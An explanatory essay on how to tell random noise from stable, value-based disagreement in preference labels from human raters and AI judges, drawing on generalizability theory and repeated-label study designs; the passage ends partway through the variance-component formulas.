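# Separating rater disagreement from noise when AI judges replace human judges

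## Why two preference labels for the same pair can differ

A preference label is a judgment of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers of language models collect these labels in very large numbers to train their models and to compare finished ones. Until about 2022, people supplied nearly all of them. Since then, developers have given much of the work to AI judges, which are language models prompted to give preference labels or scores in place of a person. An AI judge is cheaper and faster than a person, and its labels vary less. Given the same pair several times, it mostly picks the same response, whereas a handful of people would often disagree. The lower variance may mean that the labels are better, but it may also mean that a real difference of opinion is missing from the data.

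### From choices to a reward model

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in the RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that developers use preferences "when there is no right answer". Nobody can write a rule for which of two tones is kinder, but people can compare two responses and choose one.

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes how those choices are used to train a model. A language model that has already learned from example answers to follow instructions produces two responses to each instruction, and a rater picks one. The researchers then train a second model, the reward model, on thousands of these picks, so that it gives higher scores to the kind of response raters chose. The reward model then replaces the raters. One way to use it is to generate many responses to a new instruction (usually 1,024 in these experiments) and keep the highest-scoring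 one. Another is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the original model step by step toward responses that score well, with a penalty for changing too much. With human labels, reinforcement learning raised the model's win rate from 44% to 55%. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the model's response to that of a fixed reference model.

Standard reward modeling assumes that all the labels come from one hidden reward function, perhaps with some randomness. So the reward model gives each response a single score, regardless of who is asking. If half the raters consistently prefer a blunt answer and the other half a gentle one, training pushes the two scores close together, just as it would if every rater had chosen at random.

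### How AI judges took over much of the labelling

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic first tried AI preference labels in 2022, training a reward model on a mixture of human and AI preferences. At Google, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of label directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, training some models on human labels and others on AI labels. They gave an AI judge instructions, a text and two candidate responses, and recorded the probability that it would answer "1" or "2". Because the order of the candidates can affect a language model's answer, they ran every pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. On a summarization task, people preferred the model trained on AI labels to a baseline trained on neither set of labels 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on human labels. The two models tied when compared with each other. The AI labels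 cost less than a tenth as much as the human labels.

In *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 produce over a million pieces of feedback on about 256,000 responses. Their steps to make its scores steadier included defining each score from 1 to 5 and having it score four responses in one call. According to Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, AI-made training data only worked once models of GPT-4's class arrived.

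AI judges now routinely replace human ones. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that its model Claude ranks possible responses, and that these rankings can be used to train later versions. AI judges also do a good deal of evaluation. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), GPT-5 served as a judge alongside 36 people, and its ratings tracked the group's average more closely than those of 29 of the 36. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable* that AI judges were adopted before anyone had properly checked whether they measure what their users think they measure.

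### One pair, five reasons

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his chest has felt tight on the stairs for two weeks, and asks whether he can wait until after his holiday to see a doctor. One response bluntly says no, this can be a sign of heart disease, and he should see a doctor this week. The other gently says that chest tightness has many causes, that worrying is natural, and that a check-up before the trip would let him enjoy it. Two raters, Ruth and Omar, have instructions to choose the more helpful response. Ruth picks the blunt one and Omar picks the gentle one.

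Omar may have preferred the blunt answer but pressed the wrong key, or he may have been skimming by his two-hundredth pair. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) lists lapses of attention and mistakes among the human limits that cause some disagreement on even the simplest tasks. Another kind of slip is missing an error in a response. If one response had given a wrong dose, Ruth might have caught it and Omar missed it. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted disagreements by cause, using 100 examples from each of two preference datasets. One of its categories covers errors that are hard to spot or that people weigh differently.

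A rater can also mean what he chose and still choose differently next week. If he finds the two responses nearly equal, his mood can decide the choice. For example, a man whose mother has just come home from hospital may react differently to a blunt response. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) summarizes a 2021 taxonomy by Basile and colleagues that treats such changes in a person's mental state as a separate category. The resulting label is about as hard to reproduce as an accidental one, even though the rater made no mistake.

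A constant lean affects a rater's labels on every pair, whatever the subject. For example, a rater might always favour the response that appears second on the screen. When raters give scores instead of choices, the lean takes the form of severity, with one rater marking everything low. AI judges can also have large leans. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI judges mark the same 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart.

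Ruth and Omar also interpreted "helpful" differently. Ruth took it to mean medically sound, while Omar took it to mean easy for a worried man to act on. They might well have agreed if the instructions had specified which meaning to use. Chehbouni and colleagues point to a review of twenty years of human evaluation of machine-written text, which found that vague instructions and undefined criteria were widespread and left annotators with different ideas of the task. An ambiguous user prompt can also cause disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* describes pairs in which each response answers a different, valid reading of the request.

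Finally, the two raters may hold different values. Ruth thinks a doctor owes a patient the plain truth about risk. Omar thinks frightening people is harmful in itself and makes them put off seeing doctors. Both read the instructions carefully and understood them the same way. They will disagree again next month, and on other pairs where candour conflicts with comfort. Disagreement that comes from lasting differences in values or taste is called value pluralism. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) includes one case study of human labels in which stable tendencies of individual annotators accounted for much of the disagreement, and ambiguous items alone could not explain it.

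Asking Ruth and Omar to label the pair again would help separate these reasons. Slips and changes of mind tend to produce a different label the second time, while the lean, the misreading and the difference in values produce the same one. A disagreement that persists therefore doesn't prove a difference in values, since a person who has misunderstood the instructions will usually misunderstand them again.

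Researchers also define "noise" differently. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* counts disagreement caused by unclear guidelines or inattention as noise, and disagreement that draws on people's beliefs and experiences as signal. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates systematic from random variation, because a model can learn only the systematic part. A misreading that a rater repeats on every pair would be noise under the first scheme and systematic variation under the second. Which scheme suits an evaluation depends on how its labels will be used.

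### What an agreement rate leaves out

Variance measures the spread of a set of labels as their average squared distance from the mean. If the blunt answer is coded as 1 and the gentle one as 0, the variance of the labels on this pair is zero when all raters choose the same answer and greatest when they split evenly. This single number combines the effects of all five reasons.

Most labelling studies report agreement between raters. The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which two raters choose the same response. Cohen's kappa corrects this rate for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, defines kappa as the amount by which observed agreement exceeds chance agreement, divided by the amount by which perfect agreement would exceed it.

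Neither the agreement rate nor kappa shows whether two raters disagree because their preferences differ or because they make mistakes. Suppose Ruth and Omar label 100 pairs and agree on 70. They might share every preference and disagree on the other 30 only because of labelling mistakes. If they labelled the pairs again, the disagreements would then fall on other pairs, and each rater would contradict some of their own earlier labels. Or they might make no mistakes and have different preferences on exactly the 30 pairs that involve a choice between candour and comfort. They would then disagree on the same 30 pairs in a second round. In both cases the agreement rate is 70%, and kappa is 0.4 if both raters choose the first response half the time.

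Random noise and systematic disagreement affect a reward model differently. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) showed that machine learning can tolerate unreliable labels as long as the disagreement looks like random noise. If the disagreement follows a pattern, the model learns that pattern too, and its measured performance looks better than it is. *Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes a partial remedy in which each annotator's labels are checked against their own earlier labels as well as other people's. If annotators are consistent with themselves but disagree with one another, the likely cause is differing perspectives. If they are also inconsistent with themselves, the items are probably ambiguous or difficult.

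Correlation, the other common measure, doesn't detect a constant lean toward harsh or lenient scores. The 12 judges in Sunkavalli's audit had nearly the same correlation with human scores, between .47 and .56, even though the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart. An agreement rate usually falls when one rater leans, but the cause can't be identified from the fall alone.

The early evidence that AI judges vary less has the same weakness. Dubois and colleagues put the variance of human labels at 0.35 and that of a GPT-4 judge at 0.1, although the two matched the human majority about equally often (66% and 65%). The documentation of *AlpacaEval*, a related tool for ranking chat models, lists 34.3% for people and 14.6% for its main GPT-4 judge. These are error rates, which count how often one label departs from the majority of three others on the same pair. In *AlpacaEval*'s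 data, the four human labels came from four different people, while the AI labels came from repeated calls to one judge. All five reasons can therefore contribute to the human figure, but a difference of values between judges cannot contribute to the AI figure. Some of the 14.6% may even be a lean, because the tool shuffles the order of the responses, and a judge that favours whichever comes first will give different labels when the order flips.

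Dubois and colleagues modeled two sources of human variability in their simulator. They used 13 differently prompted AI judges to imitate the differences between raters, and flipped a quarter of the labels at random to imitate the inconsistency within each rater.

### Generalizability theory

Educational testers faced this problem long before AI labelling. *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2000) explains that classical test theory divides an exam score into a true score and a single undifferentiated error term. Generalizability theory replaces that term with several, one for each source of variation and each combination of sources. The first article on the theory appeared in 1963, and its founding book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam), followed in 1972. *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan,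 2001) gives an extended modern treatment. A California science assessment from around 1990 illustrates the theory's use. Students carried out five practical tasks, such as classifying leaves and testing lake water, and three raters scored all the work. The raters added almost nothing to the variance in scores. Nearly half of it arose because students who did well on one task did worse, relative to other students, on the next. The assessment therefore needed more tasks, and adding raters would have barely helped.

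Bayerl and Paul (2007), in *Identifying Sources of Disagreement*, applied generalizability theory to the annotation of language data. They reanalysed a study in which four teams had transcribed speech sounds. Differences between the teams explained only 0.41% of the variance, which suggests that retraining the transcribers would have done little to improve agreement. The level of detail required in the transcriptions explained 34%, and the type of consonant another 26%. Bayerl and Paul describe percentages and kappa as a "summary index" for a first look at how much disagreement there is, and generalizability theory as a second step for finding its sources. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, have since applied the theory to AI raters of essays. For preference labels, it can separately estimate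 a rater's constant bias, disagreements that persist on particular pairs, and each rater's inconsistency from one occasion to the next, provided that the same raters label the same pairs more than once. Misread instructions and differences in values both count as persistent disagreement, so distinguishing them requires further evidence.

*Synthetic Data*, Manning's outline of a chapter in Lambert's textbook, gives a popular rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. If replacing people with an AI judge removes only slips and changes of mind from the labels, "noise" is a fair word for what is lost. It is a poor word for Ruth and Omar's disagreement over what a doctor owes a patient. When an AI judge's labels vary less than people's do, it therefore matters which of the five reasons for differing labels has gone.

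## Deciding which disagreements to keep

Suppose Ruth and Omar label their pair again a month later and each makes the same choice. Whether their disagreement is an error still depends on what the labels are for. If a hospital wants one standard reply for all its patients, the disagreement makes that reply harder to choose. A developer who wants a chatbot to suit each user needs to know that Ruth likes candour and Omar likes comfort. So an evaluator has to choose a target, the quantity the labels should estimate, before calculating anything.

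### Three targets

An evaluator may want to estimate the average judgment of a population. If people simply choose between responses, this is the share who prefer the blunt one, and if they give graded judgments, it is their mean strength of preference. The evaluator could also want the spread of judgments, meaning how many people hold each view, or each person's own judgment, so that the result for Ruth can differ from the result for Omar.

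You can't always distinguish disagreement between raters from inconsistency within each rater using one round of labels. Suppose 60 of the 100 raters in one town always choose the blunt response and the other 40 never do, while in a second town of 100, every rater chooses it 60% of the time. In both towns, about 60% of the labels will favor the blunt response, and the variance of the labels will be about 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

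The target determines how to treat severity, stable disagreement and within-rater noise:

| Target | Severity | Stable disagreement | Within-rater noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average judgment | Error, but it cancels when the same raters score everything under comparison | Error, because another sample of raters would give another average | Error |
| Spread of judgments | Signal if it reflects a stricter standard, error if it is only a habit of using the scale | Signal | Error |
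| Each person's own judgment | Signal if it reflects a stricter standard, but it does not affect which of two responses the person prefers | Signal | Error |

When the target is the town's average, stable disagreement is an error only in a statistical sense. Nobody has judged badly, but a sample with too many raters like Ruth gives the wrong average. Severity is harder to classify, because a rater who marks everything low may have high standards or may avoid the top of the scale. A bias toward whichever response appears second is an error for every target.

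Within-rater noise is also an error whatever the target, and it doesn't simply average out when raters record only their choice. Suppose 80% of a population prefers the blunt response, and every rater presses the wrong key one time in ten. The blunt response then gets 74% of all labels (72% from people who prefer it and 2% from people who don't). The minority appears to be 26% of the population instead of 20%, and collecting more labels makes that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the true figure.

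*From Ground Truth to Measurement* writes rater i's own judgment of item j as μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where μⱼ is the shared judgment and δᵢⱼ is the rater's lasting departure from it. An evaluator whose target is μⱼ treats δᵢⱼ as error, while one whose target is μᵢⱼ treats it as part of the answer. The choice of target changed the results of the paper's case study, in which four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another. When the researchers counted departures from the consensus as errors, ambiguity in an item raised the odds of an error about ninefold. This result is partly circular, because they identified ambiguous items from the labels themselves. When they counted only labels that the annotator later rejected, ambiguity lowered the odds by about a third.

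A model can also be right about a whole population while being wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an invented example with two groups of equal size. In the first group 80% of people choose option A, and in the second 20% do. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second is wrong by 60 percentage points about each, but its prediction of 50% for the whole population is correct.

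The instructions given to raters help determine what their labels measure, even if nobody intended it. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive labelling, in which raters give their own views, from prescriptive labelling, in which they apply one view set out in guidelines. They gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. The group that answered whether they personally found each post hateful reached a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.20. The group with detailed guidelines reached 0.78, and a control group with only a short definition of hate speech reached 0.15. The guidelines required raters to set aside their own views of what is hateful and probably didn't change those views, so high agreement under a detailed rubric isn't evidence that people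 hold the same views.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) uses a descriptive design for preference labels. Its 3,603 raters, in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, were instructed to rely only on their own opinions and values. Such labels suit a study of how much judgments vary or of how each person judges, but they would be a poor way to check whether responses follow a company's policy.

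### Three positions on disagreement

*Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, makes the best-known case for reducing disagreement. Sibony's website defines noise as "variability in judgments that should be identical". The book divides it into level noise, occasion noise and pattern noise, which correspond respectively to severity, within-rater noise and stable disagreement. Sibony and Sunstein say that pattern noise reflects people's values and tastes, but they still count it as noise and think it is often the largest of the three.

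One argument for reducing disagreement is that it improves accuracy. Kahneman explained to Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* that the average squared error of a set of judgments equals the square of their bias plus the square of their noise. If the bias stays the same, reducing the scatter reduces the error, whether the scatter came from tiredness or deep conviction. An organization can also measure the scatter without knowing the right answer. At one insurance company, underwriters' judgments of the same cases varied by about 55%, though executives had expected about 10%.

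The other argument is about fairness. In a study of criminal judges that Sibony and Sunstein describe, the average sentence was seven years, and the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. Both judges may have had respectable views about punishment, but a defendant could still object to serving the longer sentence because of which judge was free that day. This argument doesn't assume there is a correct sentence, so it applies to differences in values as well as to mistakes.

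Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, argue that disagreement is information. A rater whose labels fall far from the group's mean is biased in the statistical sense, but need not be prejudiced or wrong. Suppose one of ten raters belongs to the community that a post insults, and only she recognizes the slur. A majority vote would discard her label. Averaging also gives raters equal weight, even when some know more or have much more at stake in the result. Even apparent errors can be informative. Fleisig and colleagues cite a study of Venezuelan image labellers who made "errors" because some Spanish words cover slightly different sets of objects from their English translations.

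In *Diverging Preferences*, raters were divided on 39% of the pairs in one preference dataset and 24% in the other. Standard reward models favoured one response about as decisively on these pairs as on pairs where raters agreed. A reward model that predicted a range of scores for each response was better at distinguishing the two kinds of pairs.

Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that preference datasets should preserve people's legitimate differences as a matter of principle, even at extra cost. *Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself, and on this view an evaluator should keep legitimate disagreement even where it isn't informative. They note that language models influence what people decide and believe, so a consensus that exists only in the training data could affect a whole society. They accept that some decisions need a single answer.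 A court has to issue one ruling, but it can publish the dissenting opinions with it, and an AI system could likewise give one answer and record the views against it.

Xu and colleagues want to preserve "legitimate" disagreement but not plain mistakes, and they acknowledge that the two remain hard to separate. Somebody has to separate them before the principle can guide a dataset.

### Sentencing, fact-checking and moral advice

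Much of this dispute comes from the examples each side chooses. In sentencing, interchangeable officials make binding decisions on behalf of one institution. Kahneman told Nesterak that *Noise* is about situations like this, where an organization wants to speak with one voice. He did not want film reviewers to be identical.

Fact-checking questions have correct answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion, so the average judgment matters only as evidence of what is true. A dissenting label is worth checking because the claim may be ambiguous, or the rater may know something the others don't. Once the facts are clear, though, there is no reason to keep wrong labels.

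Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to tell her dying father that the family business has failed. Some people would always tell him and others never would, so averaging their answers may produce a position that nobody holds. If the aim is to learn what people think she should do, their lasting differences are the result to report.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* arranges tasks on a similar scale, from things anyone can observe, such as how often a name occurs in a document, through patterns that guidelines can define, to judgments that draw on personal experience and belief. The paper retells the story of researchers who pursued agreement too hard while classifying violence on television. Their raters agreed with one another, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would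 have accepted.

A conflict remains where an institution must give a single answer to a question of values, as in sentencing. American judges resisted the sentencing guidelines of 1984 because they thought sentences should rest on their own sense of justice. Kahneman said that when the guidelines became advisory in 2005, the noise returned to roughly its old level and the judges were happier. The same problem arises with a chatbot's default answer when it has no information about the user. The fairness argument in *Noise* supports one consistent policy, while the argument of Xu and colleagues supports an answer that shows the user how people differ.

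### Why stable labels are not always values

A rater's misunderstanding can be as stable as their values, so repeating the labels is not enough to decide which disagreements to keep. If Omar takes "helpful" to mean "polite", he will choose the politer response every time. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* describes a subtler case, in which a rater thinks sarcasm is offensive but regularly fails to notice it, and so breaks their own standard in the same way each time. Checking which raters agree with each other is not enough either. Some pairs of annotators in the paper's case study consistently accepted each other's labels, but the paper warns that they may have shared a rule of thumb, training or expertise.

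Asking raters to explain their labels helps show which disagreements to keep. For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) collected the labels for that case study and had the four annotators explain each one. At least a month later, the annotators read all the explanations without names attached and judged whether each made sense. They accepted 88.6% of their own. However, they had given 878 labels to 500 items, counting each label once per item, and 129 of these no longer had the support of anyone who had chosen them. Dropping those labels reduced the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so a good deal of disagreement remained.

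Omar might well accept his own explanation a month later, since he would still think that "helpful" means "polite". But anyone who read his explanation, "this one is more polite", would see that he had misunderstood the word. Asking him what he took the word to mean is safer than giving him a stricter definition and seeing whether he changes his label, because a strict definition can also make people set their values aside, as the hate-speech guidelines did.

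A person's labels can also change while their values stay the same. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, repeating some pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 82 participants, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on uncontroversial pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on controversial ones. Participants changed their answers most often when the two patients were nearly equal according to the participants' own priorities, which the researchers estimated from their choices. The researchers point out that someone who is indifferent between two patients can pick either without any change in priorities.

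A rater torn between candour and kindness may choose differently each time she sees the same pair of responses. Each change counts as within-rater noise, but her tendency to change her answer on this pair and not on others is stable. If she chooses candour 60% of the time, a single label records a firm preference that she doesn't have. Collecting several labels from her, or letting her declare a tie, would represent her view more accurately. Neither would show whether she is indifferent or cares a great deal about both values, so someone would have to ask her.

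Some errors produce no disagreement. Suppose one response claims that chest tightness is harmless if it goes away with rest. This is false, because tightness that comes with effort and eases with rest is a typical sign of heart disease. If every rater believes the claim, they may all pick that response, both now and a month later, and the labels would be wrong despite having no variance. If only half the raters believe it, the mistake looks like stable disagreement. Their explanations, even if sincere, would repeat the false claim, so correcting the mistake requires checking the medical facts. *Diverging Preferences* found that errors in the responses contributed to disagreement in 14% and 24% of the divided pairs it examined in its two datasets.

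A preference for short answers is also stable, and no fact can refute it. Length was the most common cause of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*, contributing to 38% and 44% of the divided pairs in its two datasets. A developer who wants each user's own preference should keep this one in the data, but an evaluator who wants to know which answer is medically sounder should treat it as an error. The preference may also come from the job rather than the person. A rater who earns a fixed sum per pair has good reason to prefer answers that are quick to read, but might want far more detail about their own chest pain. An interview could reveal whether this is the case.

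Repeated labels show only that a disagreement between raters persists. Finding out why requires asking raters for their reasons, interviewing them and, where the responses they rated make factual claims, checking those claims against evidence from outside the group.

### Whose differences count

Each target also refers to a population that somebody has to choose, and developers often choose it just by hiring whoever is available. Fleisig and colleagues note that American workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, are younger and more often white than the country as a whole. A few very active workers can also supply much of a dataset. According to Xu and colleagues, reports on major models have included almost no information about annotators' backgrounds since 2022.

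Several populations could reasonably supply the raters. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* favours the people who will use the product, at least where they need to agree with its decisions. Fleisig and colleagues emphasize the people a system affects, who may never use it. Röttger and colleagues mention one such project, in which women journalists labelled harassment aimed at them. A representative sample of the public gives every citizen the same say and doesn't leave the developer to decide who is affected, but it is expensive. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing public opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per item, and one study they cite recruited 641 annotators to label 15 examples.

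*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) selects panels of raters by lot (sortition), with quotas that make them resemble the public. The paper presents this as a way to make alignment decisions more legitimate, but warns that demographic quotas are an imperfect substitute for values. *Beyond Consensus* reviews research that supports this warning. Race, gender and politics are related to some judgments of toxic language, but group identity does not reliably predict how an individual will label it. One study found that moral values influenced judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture did. A panel that matches the census could therefore still leave out a common moral outlook.

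Even with the right population, an evaluator has to decide which of its disagreements to keep. One modest test is whether raters would still disagree if they had correct information and clearly understood the task. Omar would probably keep his view of what a doctor owes a patient, but not his misreading of "helpful." The test has the advantage that the evaluator doesn't have to approve of the answer, but some prejudices would also pass it. Röttger and colleagues cite evidence that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and some of those annotators might keep their labels no matter how much was explained to them.

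An evaluator could exclude views that demean other people. Critics can fairly reply that this imposes the evaluator's own values in the name of quality control, and that another evaluator could use the same power against an unpopular minority. Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in written guidelines, because people can read the rule and object to it. They add that the guidelines may disregard minority beliefs if marginalized people don't help draft them. Counting every stable view equally avoids such a rule, but it is also a moral choice, and it harms the people whom the majority looks down on. *Beyond Consensus* finds that most fairness evaluations in this field describe differences between groups without saying which ones would be acceptable. An evaluator who keeps or excludes a view therefore has to defend that decision on moral grounds.

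## Designing the labelling study and estimating the variance components

Collecting a second label from everyone would distinguish the two towns in which 60% of labels favour the blunt response. In the first town, each person's choice is fixed, so all 100 people repeat their first answer. In the second, each person chooses the blunt response 60% of the time, so about 36% of people choose it twice and 16% reject it twice. In total, about 52% repeat their first answer.

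### What single choices cannot show

In both towns, different people disagree with one another 48% of the time. People in the first town never disagree with themselves when asked again, while those in the second do so 48% of the time. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) codes a choice of one response as +1 and of the other as −1, and defines persistent disagreement, τ, as the variance across people of each person's long-run average answer. This variance equals the covariance between two labels from the same person. The paper proves that the rate at which different people disagree, minus the rate at which people disagree with themselves, is exactly τ/2. So τ is 0.96 in the first town and zero in the second. With choices coded 1 and 0, the variance is a quarter of τ. In the first town that is 0.24, which is all the variance in the labels.

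A forced choice can also hide ties. In a third town, 20% of people prefer the blunt response and the other 80% see no difference and pick at random. This town also votes 60/40, and 60% of its people repeat their answer when asked again. But retest agreement is also 60% in a town without ties where half the people choose the blunt response 80% of the time and the other half choose it 40% of the time, so repeats alone don't reveal the ties. Saravanan and colleagues show that a 60/40 vote is compatible with any share of ties from zero to 80%, and with any τ from zero up to 0.96 minus that share. A study needs both repeats and a "no preference" option to recover the share of ties and τ together.

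Estimating τ for one pair takes many people. The paper gives sample sizes that guarantee the right choice among averaging the disagreement away, personalizing the response and asking for more information. If the pair's true τ and share of ties each lie at least 0.2 from the cut-off the evaluator has set for them, the formula requires about 3,800 people who label the pair twice, 15,300 who label it once and 240 who have a tie option for 95% confidence. These are worst-case figures. In the paper's simulations, 512 single labels and at most 64 of each other kind were enough to identify the right action reliably. A study that covers many pairs needs far fewer people per pair, but it then estimates the average stable disagreement across pairs and provides little information about any particular pair.

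Repeats also help in economics. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) models a population with several types of chooser and finds that, in all but exceptional cases, data from several choice occasions are enough to recover how often each type chooses each option. Richer questions can sometimes replace repeats. Saravanan and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis that rankings or three-way comparisons can recover differences between people that two-way comparisons do not reveal. Unlike comparing the two disagreement rates, that approach relies on a model of how preferences produce rankings.

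### How many labels each person should give

Two labels per person are enough to estimate how much people vary in their probability of choosing the blunt response, but not the shape of the distribution. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, treat each person as a coin with its own bias. They prove that t tosses per coin give no information about the biases beyond their first t moments, which are the averages of the biases, their squares, and so on up to their t-th powers.

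For example, one population might have a quarter of people who always choose the blunt response, a quarter who never do and half who are evenly torn. In another, half the people might choose it about 85% of the time and half about 15%. Both populations split 50/50 overall, and in both, 75% of people give the same answer twice. With three labels per person, 62.5% of people in either population give the same answer every time. With four, the shares are 56% in the first and 53% in the second, and it would take about 2,000 people to detect a gap that small. The distinction matters to an evaluator who wants to know whether there are two firm camps with an undecided middle, but not to one who only wants the amount of stable disagreement.

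Tian and colleagues also show that with t labels per person, no method can guarantee an average error below 1/(4t), however many people take part. The error is the average distance the estimated choice probabilities would have to move to match the true ones. This limit is 12.5 percentage points with two labels per person and 5 points with five.

Counting each person's answers does worse than this. In the second town, two labels each would make 36 of the 100 people look as if they always choose the blunt response and 16 as if they never do, although all 100 are alike. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) study an alternative prompted in the 1960s by F. M. Lord's work on test scores. It finds the distribution of choice probabilities that makes all the answers together most likely. When there are few labels per person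 and very many people, its error shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of labels per person, while the error of simple counting shrinks only in proportion to 1/√t.

Repeated labels from the same person are again useful if the target is people's average strength of preference and the labels record only which response they chose. Reward modeling usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of choosing a response are proportional to its advantage in utility, or how much more the person values it. Suppose 80% of people choose the blunt response 65% of the time, and the other 20% choose it 3% of the time. The blunt response gets 52.6% of the labels, but the gentle response has higher average utility because the minority's preference is so much stronger. If everyone instead chose the blunt response 52.6% of the time, the blunt response would have higher average utility.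 With one label per person, the data look the same in both cases.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that one comparison per user can fail to identify the option with the highest average utility, even with unlimited users. If users choose an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 about 99% of the time, any method that relies on one comparison per user will, in the worst case, deliver less than 40% of the average utility available.

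Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many repeats solve this problem when the aim is to rank chatbots. The number depends on Δ, the smallest gap in average utility between any two chatbots. Estimating each user's utilities and then averaging them requires a number of repeats that grows with 1/Δ², so halving the gap quadruples it. Better methods need a number that grows only with log(1/Δ), the best possible rate. One of them randomly varies the number of repeats from user to user and gives extra weight to the few users with many repeats. In simulations it averaged between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per user and task, which is still more than existing platforms collect. Aiyer and Shao note that the chatbot-comparison site LM Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in January 2024, or fewer than three votes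 per user across all prompts.

These results on utility assume that inconsistency is a sign of weak preference, so a rater torn between candour and kindness would look nearly indifferent. Graded labels partly avoid this problem because raters report the strength of their preference directly. Two labels per person and item are enough to estimate variance components, which depend only on the second moment.

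### The crossed model

In a fully crossed study, every rater labels every item on every occasion. Let X be the label that rater r gives item i on occasion o, on a scale from −3 (the second response is much better) to +3 (the first is much better). Generalizability theory writes it as a sum of effects:

Xᵢᵣₒ = μ + νᵢ + νᵣ + νₒ + νᵢᵣ + νᵢₒ + νᵣₒ + eᵢᵣₒ

Here μ is the overall mean, and each other term is a departure from what the terms before it predict. The effects are uncorrelated with one another, so their variances add up to the total variance of a label:

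σ²(X) = σ²(i) + σ²(r) + σ²(o) + σ²(ir) + σ²(io) + σ²(ro) + σ²(e)

The table gives the meaning of the seven components, with values for an invented human labelling study whose total variance is 2.50.

| Component | Meaning for preference labels | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Item, σ²(i) | Pairs differ in how strongly raters on average favour the first response | 1.00 |
| Rater, σ²(r) | Severity: a rater leans one way on every pair | 0.05 |
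| Occasion, σ²(o) | All labels shift together from one session to the next | 0 |
| Item-by-rater, σ²(ir) | Stable disagreement about particular pairs | 0.60 |
| Item-by-occasion, σ²(io) | All raters change their view of one pair, perhaps after a news story | 0.05 |
| Rater-by-occasion, σ²(ro) | One rater leans differently in different sessions | 0.05 |
| Residual, σ²(e) | One rater's label for one pair changes for no reason the other terms capture | 0.75 |

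The residual combines a three-way interaction with all remaining variation. Anand (2026) points out in *Ask Which, Not How Good* that a design with one label per cell can't separate the two. This doesn't matter here, because both change from one occasion to the next and so belong to within-rater noise. That noise is 0.85 in the example, the sum of the four components that involve an occasion.

The evaluator also has to decide which response in each pair counts as the first. If the blunt response is always first, Omar's general preference for comfort pulls all his labels the same way and appears as severity. If a coin toss decides the order, the same preference raises some labels and lowers others, so it appears as stable disagreement. The coin toss is the safer default for a mixed set of prompts, because it leaves little in the rater component except habits unrelated to content. Under either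 rule, a response coded as first has to stay first when its position on the screen changes.

### Estimating the components

The classical method uses an analysis of variance. For each source of variation, it computes a mean square from the squared deviations of the relevant averages. Each mean square has an expected value that combines several components according to a simple rule. Take every component whose label contains the letters of that source, multiply it by the number of levels of any facet it lacks, and add the results. The residual counts as containing all three letters. For nᵣ raters and nₒ occasions, the rule gives:

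E[MS(e)] = σ²(e)

E[MS(ir)] = σ²(e) + nₒσ²(ir)

E[MS(i)] = σ²(e) + nᵣσ²(io) + nₒσ²(ir) + nᵣnₒσ²(i)

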